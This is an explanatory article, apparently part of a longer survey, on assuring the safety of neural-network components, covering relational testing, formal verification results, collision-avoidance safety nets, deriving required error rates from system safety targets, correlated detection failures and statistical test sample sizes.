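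| Credit risk | Asking for a larger loan should not make approval more likely | Neural network 6 of 10, decision tree 6 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | If the model recognises the blurred image, it should recognise the original | 1 of 1 |
| Spoken commands | If the model recognises the noisy recording, it should recognise the original | 1 of 1 |
| Hotel reviews | Adding negative comments should not make the detected opinion more positive | 4 of 4 |
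| Moon landing | Lowering the ground should not turn a landing into a failure | 2 of 2 |
| Two-legged walking | Smoothing the ground should not turn a success into a failure | 2 of 2 |

The number of violations varied widely. The digit model, which was 98 per cent accurate, produced an average of 15.6 distinct violations in 5,000 tests. When the tests added misdemeanours to a person's record, the neural network lowered the predicted risk in about 620 distinct cases, while the decision tree never did. The two models had almost the same accuracy, 74 and 72 per cent, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

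Developers can also use the violations to improve a model. Christakis and colleagues retrained the Moon-landing policy from starting positions that had produced violations. They compared ten such training runs with ten ordinary ones, taking the policy with the fewest violations from each run. The policies trained this way had fewer violations in eight of the ten pairs and the same number in the other two.

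### What passing these tests leaves open

Thirty of the 32 properties can be tested without labels, because the transformation determines how the outputs should compare. The other two, for digits and speech, need labels because they refer to correct recognition. Testing without labels is very useful when annotation is expensive. For example, developers of a pedestrian detector could add artificial fog to a million unlabelled street images and require that every pedestrian detected in a foggy image also be detected in the clear original.

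But a detector that never reports anyone passes this test on all one million images, and a model that refuses every loan satisfies the loan property. Useless models could satisfy all 32 properties in the study. A classifier that always gives the same answer would pass the first five rows of the table, and policies that always fail would pass the last two. Of the six properties that none of the real models violated, four held because the models almost never used the feature in question. Relational tests therefore need to be used together with a measurement of accuracy.

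Passing thousands of random tests also does not show that a relational property always holds; developers need a proof for that. Two of the reoffending properties are that adding felonies must not lower the predicted risk and that removing felonies must not raise it. Over all possible pairs of people, these are the same requirement, because any pair that violates one violates the other when their order is reversed. Yet tests of the neural network found an average of 42.9 violations of the first and none of the second. The generator always started from a person in the test set, which did not include the people it would have needed to start from to violate the second property.

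### How a proof over a region works

A developer gives a proof tool a trained network, an input region and an output condition. The tool searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output violates the condition. It can find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

A tiny network is enough to show the main techniques. Suppose it slows a delivery robot that strays from the middle of a path. The input $x$ is the robot's distance from the middle in metres, from −1 (left edge) to 1 (right edge), and the output $y$ is the reduction in speed in metres per second. The network has two neurons:

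$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The requirement is that $y \le 1.5$ for every $x$ between −1 and 1, so that the robot never brakes too sharply. Testing a thousand positions would leave infinitely many untested.

Bound propagation instead sends the whole range through the network at once. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives a $y$ between 0 and 2. Because 2 is above the limit, this calculation neither proves nor refutes the requirement. For $y$ to reach 2, both neurons would have to output 1, so $x$ would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The calculation includes this impossible case because it treats the neurons as independent.

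The tool can recover the connection by branching, or splitting the problem into cases. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is between 0 and 1. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, then $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is again between 0 and 1. The two cases cover the whole region and $y$ is within the limit in both, which completes the proof.

Better bounds can make branching unnecessary. Instead of a constant upper limit for each neuron, the tool can use a straight line that lies on or above the neuron's output throughout the region:

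$$h_1 \le \frac{1+x}{2}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{1-x}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y \le \frac{1+x}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1.$$

The lines describe how each neuron depends on the input, so the two $x$ terms cancel, which proves the requirement in one step.

If the limit were 0.8, the tool could return $x = 1$, which gives $y = 1$. Anyone can confirm a counterexample like this by running the network once. Confirming a proof is harder because it requires checking the argument for every case.

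Verification runs out of time because it may have to branch into two cases at each neuron, one in which the neuron's input is positive and one in which it is not. A network with 300 neurons could therefore require up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Good bounds eliminate most of them, but not always enough to finish in time. After a timeout, it remains unknown whether the requirement holds.

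### Collision avoidance as the standard case

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated the best manoeuvre for each combination of positions and speeds and stored the results in a table, which was too large for the onboard computers. Researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less memory.

The networks used to compare proof tools have five inputs, which describe the two aircraft, and five outputs, which score the possible advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is selected. A developer can write a safety requirement for such a network as a few inequalities. The input region might contain every encounter in which the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, and the output condition might be that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

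Katz, Barrett and colleagues developed *Reluplex* (2017) to prove requirements of this kind, and used it to analyse networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Those methods had to consider both cases for too many neurons. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, Reluplex lets a neuron's recorded input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs these inconsistencies, and splits a neuron into two cases only when it has to.

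Proofs have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for ten requirements on 45 ACAS Xu networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Four requirements apply to every network and six to one network each, for a total of 186 queries. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the tools had 116 seconds per query, and three of them settled all 186. They proved that the network meets the requirement in 139 queries and found an input for which it breaks the requirement in the other 47.

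The main track of the competition had 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branching on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some of the query sets were:

| Network | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
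| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Simplified object detector (YOLO) | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The size of a network does not determine how hard a query is. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its queries allowed only one pixel to change. The object detector is more like a pedestrian detector, but its designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one and used images only 52 pixels wide. The query for the detector required at least one box to still identify the same object after small changes to the image.

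The traffic-sign results show that a network with good average accuracy can fail under small changes to its input. One of the three classifiers recognised 96.45 per cent of the signs in its German test set. No tool proved any robustness query for any of the three, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 80 per cent of the queries.

### How far to trust the tools

A proof tool is a program and may have bugs. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding tool, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

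Wrong proofs are harder to detect than wrong counterexamples. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may be better at this task, but the competition could easily have missed an unjustified proof, because the people who designed the queries had already removed most of those with counterexamples. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that another program can check. This would be a major improvement for certification, because an authority could rely on a small checker instead of the whole tool.

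Rounding creates another gap, because many tools treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds its results (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026, *VNN-LIB 2.0*). In the robot example this hardly matters, because the largest output is 1 and the limit is 1.5. If the limit were exactly 1, rounding could make the deployed network violate a requirement that the tool had correctly proved for exact arithmetic. VNN-LIB 2.0, a standard language for writing queries, requires developers to state when they accept a proof about exact numbers.

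The new standard also lets a query refer to the same network twice, so that tools can try to prove relational properties such as monotonicity for all pairs of inputs in a region. A query can also compare two versions of a network, for example after retraining. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. These results show that tools can now settle questions about pairs of inputs that random tests can only sample. A counterexample here is not necessarily a safety problem, because the best manoeuvre need not change steadily with distance or angle.

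### Checking every entry in a table

A network that satisfies all ten ACAS Xu requirements may still give bad advice in encounters the requirements do not cover. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) sets the stricter requirement that the network give the same advisory as the original table for every entry.

The study used HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. HCAS consists of 40 networks, one for each combination of eight values of time to closest approach and five previous advisories. Each network has three inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading. It has to reproduce 53,792 table entries, one for each combination of 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings. VCAS has nine networks, each with four inputs and 4,053,465 entries to reproduce.

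Since these numbers are finite and fairly small, Christensen and colleagues ran each network on every entry. Wherever a network disagreed with the table, they stored the correct advisory in a much smaller table, called the safety net. In operation, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there. A less accurate network therefore needs a larger safety net but is no less safe.

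| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Entries checked, all networks | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average time per advisory on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

By these figures, the safety nets hold roughly 7,500 corrections for HCAS and 800,000 for VCAS. Both systems would fit in the 512 MB that a current flight computer may have, whereas a system based only on tables would need at least 4 GiB. Both are also easily fast enough for an advisory updated once per second.

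Developers normally keep test data separate from training data to measure how a model performs on new inputs. Christensen and colleagues trained and tested on the same complete table, which is legitimate here because there are no other entries. In its draft guidance for machine learning, EASA asks for a numerical bound on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs, but acknowledges that such bounds are usually too loose for large networks. For the safety net, the difference in performance is exactly zero across the table.

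The guarantee holds only for the entries in the table. An aircraft can approach from any angle, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest value in the table. If the 41 bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and the system treats an aircraft at 4 degrees as straight ahead. The original system interpolates between neighbouring entries instead. An earlier safety net that Christensen and colleagues describe did cover continuous regions. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used proof tools, including Reluplex, to check each one, but they considered only one time to closest approach and one fixed speed for each aircraft.

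Scale is another limit. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, but the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,000 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full system would have about 1.2 billion entries per network, over 20,000 times as many as HCAS. A computer could still check them all, but the safety net might become too large for the aircraft.

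The method also depends on having the table, and it shows only that the system reproduces the table's advice, not that the advice is good. If the designers misjudged how quickly pilots respond, the safety net will preserve the mistake. This is a serious limitation because essentially all the flight software failures Rushby discusses came from flawed requirements.

### Can proof replace statistics?

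For a component like HCAS, there is a strong argument that it can. A test on randomly chosen encounters would leave some uncertainty about the error rate, and its result would apply only to a particular operational profile. A proof over every input has no sampling error and doesn't depend on how often each encounter occurs, so it remains valid if air traffic changes but stays within the proved region.

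The argument requires someone to write down the region and the correct outputs. A few inequalities are often enough for five inputs such as distance and speed, but there is no such rule for pedestrian detection. Checking every image is also infeasible, because a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 numbers, and the number of possible images has more than two million digits.

Researchers who want proofs about image classifiers usually prove that the network gives the same answer for every image whose colour values all stay close to those of one photograph. This property is called robustness, and it does not guarantee correctness. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original photograph, a proof of robustness shows that it also misses the pedestrian in every similar image. A network that gives the same answer for every possible input is perfectly robust. To claim correctness,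 developers need an annotator to label the photograph, and they must assume that the label is right for all the similar images too.

These regions are extremely small. One set of queries in the 2026 competition concerns classifiers for indoor robots and allows for camera movement. The α,β-CROWN tool proved 93 of the 100 queries, but a typical movement was only a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera on a car moves many thousands of times further between two frames, so a proof about one street photograph will almost never cover the next image the camera takes.

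Properties are harder to prove over larger regions, and accuracy tends to fall. Ladner and colleagues include figures for networks that classify small photographs into ten categories and were trained specifically to make proofs easier. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the tool proves robustness.

| Largest change to a colour value (out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
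|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

Certified accuracy is an average over 10,000 test images. Each proof is conclusive for its own small region, but the claim that about 66 per cent of future photographs would also pass is statistical. It depends on the test images being representative and can fail if conditions change.

Some researchers describe the region in more meaningful terms. They studied a controller that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway, and trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs. A tool can then prove that the steering command stays within a set distance of a simple reference formula over a whole range of positions. In 2026, nine tools settled all 60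 queries about this system, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to one.

This comes much closer to a claim about driving or taxiing than a region defined by pixel changes does. However, the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it leaves out a wet taxiway with glare if the network cannot produce one. To find out whether the generated images represent what the camera will capture, developers must compare them with real images.

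Proofs can still reduce how much the developers have to establish by testing. Let $p$ be the share of operation that falls in a region where a proof guarantees correct outputs, and let $r_{\text{rest}}$ be the error rate everywhere else. The overall error rate is then

$$r = (1 - p)\, r_{\text{rest}}.$$

For HCAS with inputs restricted to table entries, $p$ is 1 and the error rate relative to the table is 0. For a pedestrian detector with proofs around individual photographs, $p$ is practically 0, so the error rate must be estimated almost entirely by testing. For a case in between, suppose a proof covers 90 per cent of a controller's operation and the error rate outside the proved region is 1 per cent. The overall error rate is then 0.1 per cent, but the 90 per cent comes from observing the controller in use. If the proved region later makes up only 70 per cent of operation, the overall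 rate rises to 0.3 per cent, even though the proof is still valid.

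## From a system safety target to a required error rate

Before developers test a component, they need to know how low its error rate has to be. Pai calculates this rate for a detector of no-entry signs at airports, and finds that one that misses the sign in one image out of ten can be part of a system that misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. However, the calculation assumes that errors in successive images are independent, which is not true of real video.

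### Dividing up the safety target

The detector is part of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A camera films the view ahead, a neural network detects no-entry signs, and the system warns the crew if they are approaching a restricted area. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the warning.

In the original safety assessment, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) rated a failure of the warning as minor, because pilots are already responsible for spotting the signs and the system is extra protection in case they are distracted. On the FAA's scale, a minor failure may occur about once in 1,000 flight hours.

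Engineers use a fault tree to divide this limit among the possible causes of the failure. The tree starts with the unwanted event and branches into its possible causes, such as a random hardware failure, a malfunction of the cockpit warning or the learned component failing to report a sign. This system has a single chain from camera to cockpit, so any one of these causes is enough to produce the event. When their probabilities are small, engineers can add them up, and the total must stay within the limit, so the learned component gets only a share of it.

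| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Malfunction of the warning | 1 in 1,000 per flight hour |
| The same limit for an average flight of four hours | 4 in 1,000 per flight |
| Share for signs that the learned component misses | 4 in 10,000 per flight |
| The same share with an average of two signs per flight | 2 in 10,000 per sign |

Pai gives the last figure per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft encounters one sign each time it taxis. Engineers choose how to split the limit, and a different split would change the required error rate but not the method.

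Aviation engineers normally include only hardware failures in the calculation, because they do not assign failure probabilities to software. Pai includes the detector because its failure probability can be defined through its inputs. The original tree treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning system. Pai corrects this because a learned component can miss a sign while all the equipment is working.

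### From one sign to twelve images

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system must detect a sign from 85 metres away. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the aircraft travels about 46 metres before braking and needs another 20 metres to stop at maximum deceleration. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection.

The system uses twelve images and reports a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails in seven or more. Let $p$ be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the twelve results are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of missing the sign:

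$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{k=7}^{12} \binom{12}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{12-k}.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $k$ misses. For $p = 0.1$ and seven misses, there are 792 ways to choose which seven images fail, and each has a probability of $0.1^7 \times 0.9^5$, or about $5.9 \times 10^{-8}$. The probability of exactly seven misses is therefore $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$. Eight or more misses add only $0.3 \times 10^{-5}$, so the system misses about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the limit.

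At $p = 0.124$ the result is 2 in 10,000, which is exactly the limit. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing and a true miss rate of at most 0.124. The difference allows for uncertainty in the test, and its size helps determine how many images the test needs.

A weak detector can meet a strict target here because a single miss does no harm. With $p = 0.1$, the network misses the sign in 1.2 of the twelve images on average, and seven misses are very unlikely. But the system's miss rate rises steeply as the detector gets worse. If the per-image miss probability doubles to 0.2, the system misses 3.9 signs in 1,000, nearly 80 times as many as before.

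The number of detections needed to confirm a sign also matters a great deal:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Signs missed when $p = 0.1$ | Largest $p$ that meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 in 1,000,000 | about 0.17 |
| 6 | 5 in 100,000 | about 0.124 |
| 7 | 5 in 10,000 | about 0.08 |

Requiring very few detections would make the system report more signs that do not exist. Pai considers only taxiing scenarios with a sign present and leaves false detections for later work, but acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

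The choice of formula can also change the required error rate. Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, required five detections, and calculated a maximum per-image miss probability of 0.19. With those values, the binomial formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, which is twice the limit.

### What happens if the images fail together

The formula multiplies the probabilities of separate misses, which is correct only if missing the sign in one image does not make a miss in another more likely. But the aircraft takes all twelve images within about a second, from positions roughly a metre and a half apart, so the images show the same sign in the same light. If snow covers half the sign, the network may well miss it in all twelve.

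In the extreme case, the network either detects a sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve. If the per-image miss probability is still 0.1, the system misses 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit. Taking twelve images would then be no better than taking one, and to meet the limit the network itself would have to miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000.

Even a small amount of shared failure can prevent the system from meeting the target. Suppose the sun shines into the camera on 1 per cent of approaches, and the network then misses the sign in half of the images. On all other approaches it misses the sign in 9.6 per cent of images, so the average miss rate per image is still 10 per cent. Even if the images within each approach are independent, the system misses 39 per cent of signs when the sun is in the camera. Over all approaches it misses about 3.9 signs in 1,000, almost 20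 times the limit.

Dependence between images can also make system failures less frequent. A network that missed exactly every second image would have a per-image miss probability of 0.5, yet it would detect each sign six times, so the system would never miss a sign. The per-image rate alone therefore does not determine how often the system fails.

Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption is false because the images are correlated, but gives two reasons for using it. First, the assumption is used only to set the requirements. To show that a detector meets them, developers must test it on realistic, correlated image sequences and may not use the binomial formula. Second, random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, a network that is always wrong. Pai concludes that any detector that meets the requirements also meets the safety target.

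The argument about testing is sound, because the requirements include the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 as well as the per-image limit. Tests on whole approaches would expose a detector that fails in bright sun. The argument about random errors is much weaker, because the detector in the sun example has an average per-image miss rate of 0.1 and still misses far too many signs. Developers can use the per-image figure to guide the network's design, but the safety claim has to be based on the share of complete approaches in which the system misses the sign.

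### Evidence of long runs of misses

EASA and the company Daedalean describe two ways errors can arise in successive frames. The network may fail on one image because of a peculiarity of that exact image, and changing a single pixel might be enough to correct the output. An error in the next frame is then no more likely than usual. But if the network had little training data for the current conditions, or the task is harder under those conditions, errors are likely to continue from frame to frame.

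Researchers have found both brief and persistent misses. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with objects that a detector misses but finds in the frames immediately before and after. A rule that requires detection in six out of twelve images easily tolerates such misses. However, *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. It proposes a model in which each object is either easy or hard to detect and tends to stay that way from one frame to the next. If nine out of ten misses are followed by another miss, the average run of misses lasts ten frames, even though the overall miss rate may still be 0.1. If misses were independent at that rate, the average run would last only 1.1 frames.

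*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from recorded road data. A detector that combined camera and lidar failed to match a vehicle in its own lane for about 16 seconds (roughly 160 frames). The study counts a vehicle as missed if the detector places it more than 2 metres from its true position, so the detector may have reported it in the wrong place. Even for a detector that misses half of all vehicles, the probability of 160 independent misses in a row would be about 1 in $10^{48}$, so the errors were clearly not independent.

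Consecutive missed detections are dangerous because a vehicle needs time to react. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and varied how often it detected that vehicle and how long the gaps in detection lasted. The length of the gaps had much more effect than the frequency of detection on whether the car avoided a collision. When the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even with a low probability of detection.

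Developers can therefore write a requirement about the longest acceptable run of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker, which keeps a record of objects between frames, loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 0.1 probability of a miss, the probability of missing any given 14 frames in a row would be $10^{-14}$. But if the detector cannot recognise that type of vehicle from behind, it could miss all 14 frames on every approach.

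A monitor may be able to detect some of these runs while the car is driving. *TRIM* (2026) describes one that follows the internal activity of a lidar detector over several frames. This monitor distinguished missed objects better than an otherwise matched monitor that used only one frame.

Adding cameras makes a system safer only if they do not fail for the same reason. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince et al., 2026), a report for the FAA, considers a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after landing. A failure could be catastrophic, so the tolerable probability of failure is about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The design has three cameras, each with its own neural network. If the three failed independently, each could fail with a probability of $10^{-3}$ per hour, and the probability that all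 three failed in the same hour would be $10^{-9}$.

But darkness affects all three cameras at once. The network that Paul and colleagues selected had an average squared error of 15.7 on night images and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other conditions. They require an alarm if the three outputs disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. This alarm would not detect three networks making the same mistake. Their requirements do not include a maximum error rate for the network.

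### Errors with different consequences

Recall, the share of objects that a detector finds, fits Pai's calculation because it equals one minus the miss probability. Plain accuracy is unsuitable because it can be high even when the detector misses every object. If only 1 image in 100 contains a sign, a detector that never reports one is 99 per cent accurate.

In driving, even recall can be misleading because it counts every missed object equally. Kaul and colleagues compare missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane with missing a car 10 metres directly ahead. Both misses reduce recall by the same amount, but only the car ahead requires an immediate response.

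A common way to measure urgency is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that someone has to choose the time below which an object counts as critical, whereas a braking distance provides a threshold directly. Time to collision can also make a fast approach look safer than it is. A car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 120 metres away has a time to collision of 4 seconds, but it already needs to brake quite hard.

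Kaul and colleagues therefore calculate the braking that each missed object would require. For a stationary object at distance $R$, a car with speed $v$ and reaction time $t$ needs a deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - vt)}.$$

A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 1.1 m/s² to stop for an object 50 metres ahead, which is gentle. If the object is 10 metres ahead, the car must brake at 7.1 m/s², which is emergency braking. The score for a missed object is the highest deceleration required while the detector is missing it. The score for a phantom object, one the detector reports but that does not exist, is the total speed the car would lose by braking for it.

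The study applied these scores to three detection systems on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The counts below are for cars. Each missed or phantom car counts once, however many frames the error lasts.

| System | Missed cars | Sum of peak braking demands (m/s²) | Phantom cars | Total speed lost to phantoms (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
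| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint reported more phantom cars than AB3DMOT but would have caused a third less unnecessary braking, because each phantom led to less braking on average. BEVFusion was by far the best on phantoms but the worst on misses. A single accuracy score could easily hide this difference, which matters for safety because a phantom usually causes needless braking, while a miss can cause a collision.

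Across the systems and datasets, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds for critical errors. The scores overstate the danger of many of the rest, because the method does not take lane positions into account. On nuScenes, about 90 per cent of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for finding failures that deserve a closer look, but say they are not suitable for safety certification.

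Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, focus on where a detector places an object. Placing a truck 2 metres too close may make the car brake early, while placing it 2 metres too far away may cause a collision. Their score rewards boxes that cover the whole object as seen from the car and do not place it too far away. They combine this with a standard detection score, which also accounts for missed and phantom objects.

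In earlier simulations, the combined score had an absolute correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for the standard detection score and 0.699 for mean average precision. This is good evidence that the combined score is more relevant to safety, though it applies to the driving software and scenarios simulated, and another car might react differently to the same errors.

Liao and colleagues also trained a driving model to prioritise the nearest part of each object. Averaged over ten training runs, its collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, while its standard detection score fell from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer choosing between the two models by detection score would have rejected the one with fewer collisions.

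Safety-weighted scores can also include the severity of a collision, as *EPSM* (2025) proposes. But a weighted score is not a probability, so engineers cannot put it into a fault tree. They can instead define which errors are dangerous and limit how often those errors occur.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) derives a required error rate from a system safety target for a component that detects stop signs. An error counts as dangerous only if the component misses a sign and does not warn the rest of the system that its output may be wrong, so detecting a sign that isn't there does not count. In the example, the probability of a dangerous error when there is a stop sign must be no more than 0.002.

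Part of this allowance has to cover use outside the operational design domain. A component approved for German roads may cross into France, where its error rate is unknown. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that it always fails there. If $q$ is the share of use outside the domain and $r$ the rate of dangerous errors inside it, the requirement becomes

$$(1-q)\,r + q \le 0.002.$$

If 0.05 per cent of use is outside the domain, $r$ can be at most about 0.0015. If that share reaches 0.2 per cent, even a detector that is perfect on German roads would only just meet the target.

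## Testing whether the error rate is low enough

The runway-sign system may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. Suppose its developers film 5,000 approaches to signs and the system detects every sign. A system that misses 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit, would still pass this test about one time in seven. The number of approaches the developers need depends on how often they can accept passing a system that misses too many signs.

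### Tests without a failure

If a system fails each test with probability $p$ and the tests are independent, it passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show that the failure rate is below $p$, developers choose $n$ so that a system exactly at the limit would pass with a probability of at most $\delta$:

$$(1-p)^n \le \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

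A worse system would be even less likely to pass. For 95 per cent confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln\delta$ is about −3. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, so the developers need roughly $3/p$ tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | For 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 14,978 | 34,536 |
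| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 6.9 billion |

Raising the confidence level adds relatively few tests, but a limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many. If the limit is 1 in a billion per flight hour, each test is an hour of flight, and the 3 billion hours required is about 340,000 years.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a system whose error rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test no more than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a system that has passed is 95 per cent likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before the test.

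The zero-failure test also rejects many good systems. A system that misses 1 sign in 10,000, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 14,978 approaches without a miss. To have a 90 per cent chance, its miss rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the limit.

### When some tests fail

Developers can allow a few failures if they run more tests. Suppose $k$ of $n$ independent tests fail. The upper bound on the failure rate is the value $p_U$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur with probability $\delta$:

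$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, p_U^{\,j}\,(1-p_U)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

This is the exact binomial bound, or Clopper–Pearson bound. Software usually computes it as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. With $k=0$ it reduces to the zero-failure rule. For a limit of 2 in 10,000 and 95 per cent confidence, it gives these test plans:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a system with half the permitted failure rate passes |
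|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,978 | 22% |
| 1 | about 23,700 | 31% |
| 2 | about 31,500 | 39% |
| 10 | about 84,800 | 77% |

The developers must choose a row before they start. If they plan for no failures, see one, and then carry on to 23,700 tests with one failure allowed, a system whose error rate is exactly at the limit passes nearly 8 per cent of the time instead of 5. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) avoids this problem with bounds that remain valid whenever testing stops.

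In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the exact bound to decide whether to accept control software from a supplier that does not reveal how it works. They count a simulated run as a failure if the software exceeds its safety limits or does not complete its task, so stopping early does not count as safe. They start every run from a fresh random state to keep the runs independent. They reject the more familiar normal approximation because it is unreliable when the failure rate is near zero. After 100 tests without a failure, the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 0, whereas the exact bound is 2.95 per cent.

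### Why the runway-sign calculation gives 26,393 images

Pai calculates a sample size for the network's error rate on single images, using Hoeffding's inequality. For $n$ independent results between 0 and 1, with measured average $\hat r$ and true average $r$, the inequality is

$$\Pr\big(|\hat r - r| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

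is enough to keep the probability of a larger discrepancy below $\delta$. Pai sets $\delta$ to 0.001 and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ to 0.012, which is half the difference between the permitted miss rates of 10 per cent in testing and 12.4 per cent in use. The result is 26,393 images. The decision to use only half the difference quadruples the number.

As Pai acknowledges, this figure is pessimistic. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any results between 0 and 1, including those that vary as much as possible, such as those from a network that is right half the time. Results with a 10 per cent miss rate vary less. With the same tolerance and $\delta$, the normal approximation, which is reasonable at this rate, requires about 6,800 images.

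The difference is large at very low failure rates. To show that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, developers would need about 37 million failure-free approaches with Hoeffding's inequality, but only 14,978 with the exact binomial bound. The exact binomial bound is therefore the better choice for results that are either right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for scores that can take values in between.

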